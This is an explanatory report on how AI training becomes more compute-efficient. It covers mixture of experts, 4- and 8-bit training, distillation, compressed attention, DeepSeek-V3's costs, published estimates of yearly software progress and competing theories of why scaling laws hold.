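Outsiders estimate some 2026 training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be about 100 times the computation used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model from the same year. Developers with smaller budgets depend more on methods that reach the same result with less computation. They can use only part of the model for each token, store numbers in fewer bits, train a small model on a large one's outputs, or compare each token with less of the earlier text.

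### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. Most of the parameters are in feed-forward networks, which process each token separately after attention has combined it with information from other tokens. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these networks with many smaller ones, called experts. A small network called the router scores each expert for each token. The model sends the token only to the experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by score.

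If most tokens go to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) corrects this by adding a number to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowers the number for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few.

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) gives enough detail to count the operations for V4-Pro. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072 numbers, or 66 million parameters in total. Each of the 61 layers has one shared expert that processes every token and 384 others, six of which process any given token.

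| | Whole model | Used for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 385 | 7 |
| Parameters in experts | 1.55 trillion | 28 billion |
| All parameters | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| 6ND for 33 trillion tokens | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Only the second column counts toward training compute. The ratio of 33 between the columns overstates the saving, because V4-Pro is worse than a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would be. To measure the saving, researchers have to compare models with equal loss.

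Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, treated total parameters and compute per token as two separate ways to lower the loss. They combined the two into an effective parameter count, along which all their models improved at the same rate. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, extended Chinchilla's formula with sparsity S, the share of experts that a token does not use:

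L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/[(1 − S)^δ · N^γ]

At a fixed training budget, loss fell steadily as sparsity rose. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so the same budget could train them on more text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at every budget tested. But when memory limits the total number of parameters, too much sparsity leaves too little computation per token, and an intermediate level works best.

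Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured the saving directly. They trained more than 300 models and calculated the compute-equivalent gain of a mixture of experts over a dense model. Their law is

gain = A^(α + β·log G + γ·(log G)²)

where A is the share of experts in use, slightly adjusted, and G measures how finely the designer has divided each layer into experts. The exponent is negative, so using fewer experts gives a larger gain. The best G was around 12, and both coarser and finer divisions did worse.

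For a design that uses about 3% of its experts, the law predicted a more than sevenfold gain in compute efficiency at 10²² FLOP. Tian and colleagues tested this by comparing a sparse model, with 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters active, to a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. After training on a trillion tokens each, the sparse model had a slightly lower loss and slightly better test scores, and it had used about a seventh of the compute. This roughly sevenfold saving was about a third of the sparse model's ratio of total to active parameters, which was 21 to 1.

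The gain also grows with scale, because α falls as compute grows. With the fitted constants, 100 times the compute multiplies the gain of this design by about 1.6. The runs used to fit the law went up to only 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so its predictions for frontier models are long extrapolations. Abnar and colleagues found that sparsity lowered the loss by similar amounts at every budget. This is consistent with a growing gain, because loss falls more slowly as compute grows, so getting the same reduction from added compute alone takes a larger multiple in a larger run.

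The method requires a lot of memory. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro would fill 1.6 terabytes, the capacity of 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, even though each token uses only 3% of the parameters. Tokens also have to travel between the chips that hold different experts. Training can become unstable, too. DeepSeek traced sudden jumps in V4's loss to extreme values in the expert layers, which routing seemed to make worse. One remedy was to choose experts using slightly older parameters. This added about 20% to training time while it was on, so DeepSeek used it only after a jump.

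Models with the same loss can still differ in ability. In Abnar and colleagues' tests, sparser models did worse at reading comprehension than denser ones with the same loss, perhaps because they use less computation on each token. Writing out intermediate steps helped the sparser models more than it helped dense models with a similar number of active parameters.

### Fewer bits per number

For years, developers trained language models mainly with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 or 4 bits leaves the FLOP count unchanged, but each multiplication needs a smaller circuit and moves less data. Nvidia's GB200 chips multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit numbers. If the chip draws the same power at each precision, the energy per operation falls by the same factors. Halving the bits also roughly halves the memory the numbers take up.

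A 4-bit number in Nvidia's NVFP4 format has eight possible sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover other values, the chip groups numbers into blocks of 16 that share a scale. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.12. Dividing it by a scale of 0.02 gives 6. A 0.05 in the same block becomes 2.5, which rounds to 2 or 3 and converts back to 0.04 or 0.06. A 0.004 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero, so one large number can cause the small numbers in its block to be lost.

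To reduce the damage from rounding, developers can round a number such as 2.5 up or down at random, so that the errors average out over many updates. They can also apply a rotation that spreads an extreme value over its neighbours before rounding.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) proposed that training with fewer bits acts like training a model with fewer parameters. In Chinchilla's formula, a smaller effective parameter count replaces N, which raises the part of the loss that depends on model size. A larger model in lower precision can still be the better use of a compute budget if the savings from using fewer bits outweigh the loss of effective parameters. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that an earlier precision law of this kind fitted poorly at very low precision, and that at a given low precision, adding training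 data eventually makes the model worse. Larger models and smaller quantization blocks increase the amount of data that can be used before this happens.

8-bit training works almost as well as 16-bit training. DeepSeek (2024) compared them on two smaller models before using 8-bit training for V3, and the training losses differed by less than 0.25%, which is within the random variation between runs.

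Results with 4-bit training are more mixed. In NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained with 4 bits on 10 trillion tokens ended with a loss slightly more than 1.5% above that of an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 62.62% for the 8-bit model, but it averaged 56.7% on coding tests, compared with 59.5%.

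A gap of 1.5% can correspond to a large difference in compute. According to the corrected Chinchilla constants, a model with about 40% fewer parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would show the same gap. Making up for that loss of parameters would use much of the two- to threefold speed advantage of 4-bit over 8-bit arithmetic. This is a rough estimate, because the constants come from models with a different design, trained on different text. NVIDIA also found that switching to 16-bit numbers near the end of training reduces the gap.

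*What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) combines the best parts of several 4-bit methods. After a trillion tokens, the loss was less than 1.2% above that of 16-bit training for a dense model with 8 billion parameters, and less than 0.81% above it for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Both models kept the last 15% of their layers in 16 bits. When every layer of the dense model used 4 bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens.

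Those layers limit the speed-up. If 15% of the work stays at 16-bit speed and the rest runs four times as fast, the whole runs 2.8 times as fast. The real figure is lower because attention also stays in higher precision. Agrusa and colleagues also warn that the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker methods often looked better at first. A developer therefore needs long tests to find out whether a method that uses less computation works.

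### Distillation

In distillation, a small student model trains to match the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to possible next tokens. When a text contains "The kettle began to boil", the teacher might give "boil" 0.5 and "whistle" 0.25, whereas ordinary training uses only the fact that "boil" came next. The student therefore gets information about many possible continuations from each token. Developers can also train the student on text that the teacher has written, including its reasoning.

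*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) predicts a student model's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. As the student's size and data grow without limit, its loss approaches the teacher's. A better teacher lowers the student's loss, but a teacher too far ahead of what the student could reach by ordinary training raises it, an effect known as the capacity gap.

The saving is clearest in use. The single model that Kim and colleagues distilled from a group of eight needs an eighth of the group's inference compute. The saving in training depends on whether one counts the teacher. Suppose a 70-billion-parameter model trained like Chinchilla teaches a 7-billion-parameter student on a trillion tokens:

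| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Running the teacher over the same tokens | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Training the teacher | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Distillation, including training the teacher, takes 18 times as much compute as the student's own training. Even if the teacher already exists, running it brings the total to 4.3 times, and the developer could use that compute to train the student on 4.3 times as much text instead. Distillation is therefore most worthwhile when one teacher serves many students, when the developer reuses the teacher's saved outputs, or when the student will answer so many questions that the compute saved by its small size outweighs the compute used to train it.

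Distillation also helps followers more than leaders. A follower that can obtain the outputs of a leader's model can train on them and approach that model's level with less computation, because the leader has already trained the teacher. The developer of the best model has no stronger model to learn from, but it can distill its own model into versions that need less computation, or combine several specialist models into one. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for areas such as mathematics, coding and acting as an agent, then distilled them into a single model.

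### Cheaper attention

Attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. If n tokens have come before, processing the next takes roughly

2N + k·n FLOP

where N is the number of active parameters and k depends on the model's width and number of layers. For a whole text, the second part adds up to about k·n²/2, so a text ten times as long needs 100 times as many comparisons.

The model also has to store information about earlier tokens in a key-value cache. For each token, every layer stores a key, which the model compares with new tokens, and a value, which holds the information to pass on. In a common set-up that DeepSeek uses as a baseline, the cache takes 4,096 bytes per token in each layer. With 61 layers, the cache for a million tokens would fill 250 gigabytes, and the chip would have to read all of it to generate each new token.

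One remedy is to store less for each token. V3 keeps one compressed list of numbers from which it can rebuild the keys and values. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%.

V4 also merges tokens, using two kinds of layer that mostly alternate. The first kind merges every four tokens into one entry, and a quick scoring step selects the most relevant entries for full comparison. At a million tokens, V4-Pro fully compares each new token with 1,024 of about 250,000 entries. The second kind merges every 128 tokens into one entry and compares each new token with all the entries, about 7,800 at this length. Both kinds keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. The scoring step still covers the whole text, so computation keeps growing with length, but much more slowly.

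V4-Pro has more active parameters than its predecessor, V3.2, but with a million tokens of context it uses 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a newer model that shrinks the cache further by sharing entries between layers and storing them in 4 bits. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, or less than a gigabyte for a million tokens. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the model's computation per generated token by only a quarter. DeepSeek counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one in that comparison, so the result reflects lower numerical precision as well as fewer operations.

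Compression discards detail, and the scoring step can miss an entry that matters. DeepSeek reports strong results on long documents, but its newer models also trained on better data, so the effect of attention alone is hard to judge. The saving is small for short texts. Comparisons dominate V4-Pro's training arithmetic only beyond about 57,000 tokens, by the rule of eight times the model's width, and V4's training started with texts of 4,000 tokens. The saving matters most when models are in use, especially for agents that read large files and models that reason at length.

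### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3 combined all four approaches. It has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, compressed its key-value cache and learned some of its reasoning from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. DeepSeek published the following costs:

| Stage | Chip-hours (Nvidia H800) | Cost at $2 an hour |
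|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The number of hours is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million from general formulas and concludes that V3 follows the earlier scaling laws.

The $5.6 million total covers only the final training of V3. DeepSeek says the figure excludes earlier research and the trial runs used to choose the architecture, algorithms and data. The table also has no line for training the R1 teacher. The total is chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price, so it omits wages and does not show what DeepSeek paid for its 2,048 chips. It is fair to compare it with the cost of another model's final run, but not with OpenAI's estimated $5 billion of compute in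 2024, which includes experiments.

### Why the savings do not simply multiply

A sevenfold saving from experts and a doubling of speed from 8-bit arithmetic do not make a 14-fold compute-equivalent gain, because only the experts reduce the number of FLOP. The saving in time may not be 14-fold either. In V3, moving data between experts took about as long as the computation, and DeepSeek arranged for the two to happen at once. If each takes an hour, halving the computation time alone saves nothing, because moving the data still takes the full hour. DeepSeek therefore also sent some of the data in 8 bits. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek calculates that each gigabyte per second of connection speed can keep up with 6.1 trillion FLOP per second, so chips that compute three times as fast need connections three times as fast.

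Some methods weaken one another. To reduce the resources needed to run a model, developers can train a small one far past the Chinchilla ratio and then round its parameters to fewer bits. Kumar and colleagues found that this rounding does more harm the more text a model has trained on, and that additional training text eventually makes the rounded model worse. Combining methods can also change the best design. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the best division of compute between experts and attention depends on both sparsity and the training budget, so a division tuned for one model may not suit a sparser one.

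Savings can also reinforce one another. Suppose that, for a long document, comparing tokens takes half of the computation and work with the parameters takes the other half. Cutting either half to a tenth of its size reduces the total by a factor of 1.8. Multiplying two such gains gives 3.3, but cutting both halves reduces the total by a factor of ten. The combined effect can be larger or smaller than the product of the separate gains, so developers have to test the combination. For the same reason, multiplying the savings reported in separate papers does not give the yearly rate of software progress.

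## How fast is AI training becoming more efficient?

Software progress is the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. Researchers estimate its yearly rate by comparing finished models. Most central estimates lie between about 2 and 20 times a year, but Epoch AI found error ranges from 1.1 to 300 times.

Some papers give a halving time instead. If the compute needed halves every h months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year. A halving time of 16 months means a factor of 1.7 a year, 8 months means 2.8, and 4 months means 8.

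### Following one capability over time

The most direct method is to fix a level of performance and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown did this at OpenAI in 2020 with AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. They measured how much compute the leading classifiers of later years needed to match it, and found that the amount fell by a factor of 44 over about seven years, or a factor of 1.7 a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles every 16 months, a figure that *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) still uses as its historical rate.

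Outsiders cannot retrain the leading language models, so they have to compare whatever models companies release. Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025. Both took about the same compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher on the MMLU exam questions.

Epoch AI converts the higher score into a compute saving by looking at how MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute among GPT models without reasoning training. This trend can be used to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. Dividing that amount by the compute gpt-oss-20b actually used gives the total saving. The models are about five years apart, so the fifth root of the total gives the yearly saving, which Epoch AI estimates at a factor of 2 to 5.

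Over five years, those rates compound to an efficiency gain of between 32 and about 3,100 times. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the older methods would have needed between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP to match gpt-oss-20b. The comparison also ignores inference compute. Because gpt-oss-20b can reason at length before it answers, part of its higher score may come from longer answers rather than more efficient training.

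Comparisons of cost need even more care, because training can get cheaper without using fewer FLOP. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, a small open training project, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, whereas GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train seven years earlier. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes attributes a factor of roughly 6 to cheaper hardware and roughly 2.5 to using the chips more efficiently. Without these two factors, the 600-fold saving would be 40-fold, or 1.7 times a year.

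With more models, researchers can track several levels of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues, who built the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, divided their models into ten overlapping bands of similar capability. In each band, they fitted a line through the models that used less training compute than any before them. Depending on the band, the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 per year, with a median of about 10.

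Each band held only 6 to 12 models, so a single unusual model could change the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month for a year, efficiency would increase by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

### Fitting capability to compute and date

The second method uses all the models at once. In its simplest form, researchers fit

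θ = k · ln(C) + b(t)

where θ is a model's capability, C its training compute and t its release date. The slope k sets how much capability a given multiple of compute adds, and b rises as software improves. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same capability with ln(C) lower by Δb/k. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of

e^(Δb/k)

Software progress is the improvement that compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth left after accounting for labour and capital. Errors in the compute figures, or in the slope relating performance to compute, therefore become errors in the estimate of software progress.

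Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), applied the idea to Chinchilla's formula:

L = E + A/(q_N · N)^α + B/(q_D · D)^β

The factors q_N and q_D measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters and data. The team assumed that both grow exponentially and fitted the formula to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range from 1.5 to 64.

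Ho, Denain and colleagues used the simpler equation and took k from the LLaMA families, whose models share methods and data. With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the compute saving is e^(Δb/k) = e^1.77, or about 6 times a year. But the LLaMA 2 slope gives 4 times a year and the LLaMA 3.1 slope gives 20, and the full range of estimates is 1 to 50.

The same team tried several other methods on its data:

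| Method | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from LLaMA families | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Slope from all models | 2.7 times | 1.1–6.5 |
| Slope and yearly gain fitted together | 20 times | 7–40 |
| Records within bands of capability | 10 times | 2–400 |

The estimate in the second row is probably too low. Later models have both more compute and better software, so fitting a slope to all of them attributes some of the gains from software to compute. The narrow range in that row is misleading because it leaves out this bias.

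### The published estimates

Researchers have used both methods on other collections of models. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a statistical model to more than a hundred image classifiers and found a halving time of 9 months. Epoch AI's survey also includes Scher (2025), who followed fixed levels of capability, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who fitted a statistical model.

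*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) measures inference efficiency instead. It tracks the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on the GPQA Diamond science questions, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. The resulting rate of 3.2 times a year is similar to some training estimates, but a model can become cheaper to run without becoming cheaper to train, for example when a developer overtrains a small model.

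Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates and gives half the weight to this inference figure.

| Source | Method and models | Yearly saving | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (2020) | Fixed capability; vision, from 2012 | 1.7 times | Not available |
| Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) | Statistical; vision, about a decade | 2.5 times | 1.4–8 (95%) |
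| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Statistical; language, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 1.5–64 (90%) |
| Scher (2025) | Fixed capability; language | 16 times (median) | 2–200 (80%, around a best guess of 20) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | Statistical; language | 3 times | 2–40 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Statistical; language | 6 times | 1–50 |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Inference prices; open language models | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |
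| Tadepalli (2026) | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5 times | 1.5–7.5 |

Tadepalli's average is low partly because one of the four estimates, a gain of just 1.1 times a year, includes only improvements that reduce training compute by the same factor at every scale.

Anson Ho, a lead author on two of the studies in the table, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was that training becomes 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. Unlike most of the estimates, his is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training (the reinforcement learning and other training done after pretraining). Ho warned that his answer might change from one day to the next. He trusts "several times a year" more than any particular number, because different methods, studies of vision models and individual comparisons all support it.

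The range matters a great deal over a few years. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, efficiency gains of 2 times a year would reduce that to about 10²⁵ after three years. At 10 times a year it would take 10²³, and at 50 times a year less than 10²¹.

### Why the estimates differ

Researchers often have to rely on outside estimates of training compute. If the estimate for one model is three times too high, a comparison with a model released a year later can be wrong by the same factor. Researchers also have little data, because many models have no compute estimate and few benchmarks suit both old and new models.

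Estimates can be too low or too high depending on how they treat post-training. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues study only pretraining, so they miss improvements such as better reinforcement learning. Other studies include some of the resulting gains in test scores but usually leave out the compute that produced them, which makes software progress look faster than it was. Anthropic has given an informal figure of 3x a year for post-training but hasn't explained it.

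Developers may also tune models to well-known benchmarks. To test for this, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared benchmarks for which at least one leading developer had published a score with benchmarks for which none had. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks with published scores, which equals about a doubling of training compute at the average LLaMA slope. A doubling built up over several years would change the yearly rate only a little. But publishing a score is a weak sign of tuning, so the test could miss some of the effect.

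People also disagree about what counts as software progress. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that it was about 4x a year, and he included gains from running models more efficiently on the hardware. Byrnes suspects that this counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the chips spend longer waiting for one another. Engineers who bring utilisation back to 60% make training 1.5 times faster. A forecaster would count that gain twice by treating it as software progress while also assuming that the new chips run at 60%.

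### When better laboratories use more compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could seriously bias their result. Laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If the better laboratories also train larger models, a statistical fit can wrongly attribute gains from their better methods to scale.

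A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose ten times the compute always adds 1 point of capability, and every laboratory increases its compute tenfold each year. Better software adds another point a year, so the true amount of compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year. Laboratory A's methods are also better than laboratory B's by half a point.

| | A uses 10 times B's compute | A uses a tenth of B's compute |
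|---|---|---|
| Lead of the laboratory with more compute | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Apparent value of 10 times the compute | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Yearly gain left for software, out of 2 points | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Estimated saving | 2.2 times a year | 1,000 times a year |

In both cases the fitted equation matches every model exactly, so a researcher could not find the error by checking the fit.

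The bias can therefore go either way. Whitfill suggests that laboratories with the best methods may also have the best systems for collecting data, or that they may need less data because they are already ahead. His evidence supports the second explanation. Controlled experiments put the data exponent β at about 0.37, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues got about 0.04. Because β is in the denominator of the estimated rate of progress, an exponent nine times too small inflates that rate by the same factor.

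Applying that correction to the overall result would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to six years, or about 12% progress a year. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass because the studies differ in many other ways, and his derivation considers only data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their dataset. Progress of 12% a year would also be hard to reconcile with gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI interprets that model's advantage over GPT-3 as at least a 32-fold efficiency gain in five years.

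Using LLaMA families to estimate the slope avoids much of this bias, because methods stay the same within a family. Estimating each developer's efficiency separately is another partial remedy. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) did this with 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using the MMLU-Pro exam questions. Improvements shared across developers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a factor of roughly 3 to 4 a year.

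Their results also confirm that software quality differs widely. By their estimate, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek about 2.3 times. Even after they accounted for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. A developer might still give its best methods more compute, so Whitfill's objection applies within companies too. Experiments that assign methods and compute independently would avoid this problem.

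### Reaching an old capability and reaching a new one

A developer trying to match an old model faces an easier problem than one trying to build the best model yet. It knows the goal is achievable, and it can often train on a stronger model's outputs. It can also run more experiments, because each one is smaller.

Mertens and colleagues measured both kinds of progress. For catching up, they chose a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, adjusted for guessing, which a model had already reached by January 2023. Among major developers, the least compute used to reach that score fell from about 10²³·¹ to 10²¹·⁴ FLOP over roughly two years. This is a 50-fold drop, or about 7-fold a year. When they included small developers, the total drop was close to 8,000-fold.

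At the frontier, they found that compute mattered far more. They compared Llama 2 70B, the best performer in the first year of their data, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last nine months. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, and growth in compute alone could explain the whole improvement.

Those shares depend on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute rose nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is four times the outside guesses for some of the largest 2026 runs, and looks too high. But even a tenth of that figure would mean a 500-fold rise in compute, compared with a 7.5-fold gain from shared software progress.

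The result may not hold for reasoning models, because the data end in March 2025. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 later that year with less training compute, so software can also advance the frontier. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two kinds of progress. Software reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 6 each year among the most capable models, and about 9 among the models that got the most capability from their compute, but the ranges for the two estimates overlap widely.

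Catch-up rates matter most for rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute. *The Closing Window* (2026), which cites estimated rates of 3 to 60 times a year, warns that governments would have to keep lowering such thresholds as dangerous capabilities take less compute to reach. If the 50-fold fall also held for stronger models, a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP about two years later.

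## Where do the efficiency gains come from, and do they depend on scale?

If many of the better methods save more in larger runs, part of what looks like steady invention in a yearly rate of software progress comes from buying more compute. How much a better method can change the relationship between compute and loss depends on why that relationship follows a power law, and researchers disagree about the reason.

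### Theories that start from the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat learning as filling in a surface. A photograph of a face has millions of pixel values, but a much smaller number of factors, such as angle and lighting, determine most of them. If similar photographs lie close together, they all lie on a surface, called a manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A network divides this surface into regions and makes a simple approximation in each one.

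Halving the width of every region takes twice as many regions on a line, four times as many on a flat square, and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. If the network fits a straight line or flat plane within each region, halving its width cuts the error to a quarter and the squared error to a sixteenth. When data is plentiful, the loss therefore falls roughly as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters halves the loss in 4 dimensions but lowers it by only 21% in 12.

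By this formula, Chinchilla's model-size exponent of 0.34 implies that text has about 12 dimensions, and Kaplan's 0.076 implies about 53. Much of the difference comes from whether the fit includes a loss floor, so the theory is hard to test on language until researchers agree on the exponent.

The 4/d prediction does well when researchers control the dimension, d. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) trained student networks to imitate a teacher network and varied the number of inputs to the teacher. The exponents closely matched 4/d, but the match was less clear on standard image collections. Merging 100 image categories into broader groups left the exponent for data unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it strongly. Both results suggest that the network mainly learns the structure of its inputs. The exponent also depended on the network, rising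 with its width up to a point.

Another theory assumes that a model learns separate skills or facts, starting with the most common. Barkeshli and colleagues attribute a version of it to Michaud and colleagues. If the k-th most common skill accounts for a share of the loss proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and each skill takes up the same number of parameters, then the skills that a model with N parameters has no room for add up to a remaining loss proportional to 1/N^a. If a is 0.34, doubling the number of skills learned removes 21% of the remaining loss. The theory is also consistent with individual abilities appearing suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

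Power laws in language could help explain neural scaling laws. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the first. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives neural scaling from this pattern. Zipf's law implies that a text's vocabulary grows as a power of its length. If the text's total information content also grows as a power of its length, limits on data, parameters and compute each produce a power law in the loss. The derivation needs an extra assumption at each step, and it doesn't explain why the information in language should grow this way.

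*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the exponent for data from two measurements of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the model sees more context. The formula has no adjustable constants and closely matched the results of training GPT-2- and LLaMA-style models from scratch on two text collections.

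### Theories that start from the network

A model represents each feature of its text, such as a topic or a grammatical role, as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Each feature then slightly interferes with the others. The average squared overlap between many directions packed into m dimensions is proportional to 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

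*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that this geometry makes the loss proportional to 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. If a model instead represents only the most common features, without overlap, its loss depends on how common the remaining features are, as in the skills theory. Four families of open language models had strongly overlapping features and losses that fitted the 1/m rule.

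Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add two more effects. Layers in a language model do similar work and average out one another's errors, so another part of the loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers. The final part depends on training time. To assign a token a probability close to 1, the model must keep raising that token's score, but the corrections it receives shrink as the probability approaches 1. Liu and Gore calculate that this part of the loss falls as the inverse cube root of training time and, in ordinary training, also as the inverse cube root of the amount of text.

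A model of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters, so doubling both width and depth takes eight times the parameters and halves the part of the loss that comes from limited width and depth. That gives an exponent of 1/3 for model size. If the exponent for data is also 1/3, the compute-optimal loss falls with compute C as C^(−1/6). This exponent, about 0.167, lies between the 0.154 from Chinchilla's published constants and the 0.178 from the corrected ones.

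Liu and Gore call their theory a hypothesis. Their evidence is strongest for training time. When they let the exponent vary, four Pythia models gave values from 0.31 to 0.37. The Pythia models cover too few widths and depths to test the other two effects equally well, although Chinchilla's data fit them.

### Power laws from data that has none

The January 2026 experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues count against any theory that needs a power law in the data. They generated sequences by walking along a random graph of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, moving at each step to one of the current point's neighbours (about 13 on average) with equal probability. Neither the graph nor the walks contain a power law, and the data have no obvious manifold because each point is a separate token.

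Small transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Power laws fit better than exponential curves, with squared error about 7 times smaller for model size and 24 times smaller for data. On a second graph, where the number of links per point did follow a power law, the fits for model size were slightly worse. Power-law scaling therefore doesn't require a power law in the data, though Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that one could still develop inside the network.

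The data still affected the model-size exponent, which fell from 0.98 on artificial text in which each token depended only on the previous one to 0.55 on text written by a one-layer transformer and about 0.50 on text written by a two-layer one. The data exponent changed much less. These results are hard to reconcile with fixed exponents, but Liu and Gore expect fixed exponents only when a model can predict most tokens with confidence, which it cannot do on a walk with 13 equally likely continuations. They suggest that the theories may describe different stages of training. Language statistics predict a data exponent of 0.14 to 0.19, which is close to what models show early in training, while the scaling is steeper later.

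### Lowering the curve or making it steeper

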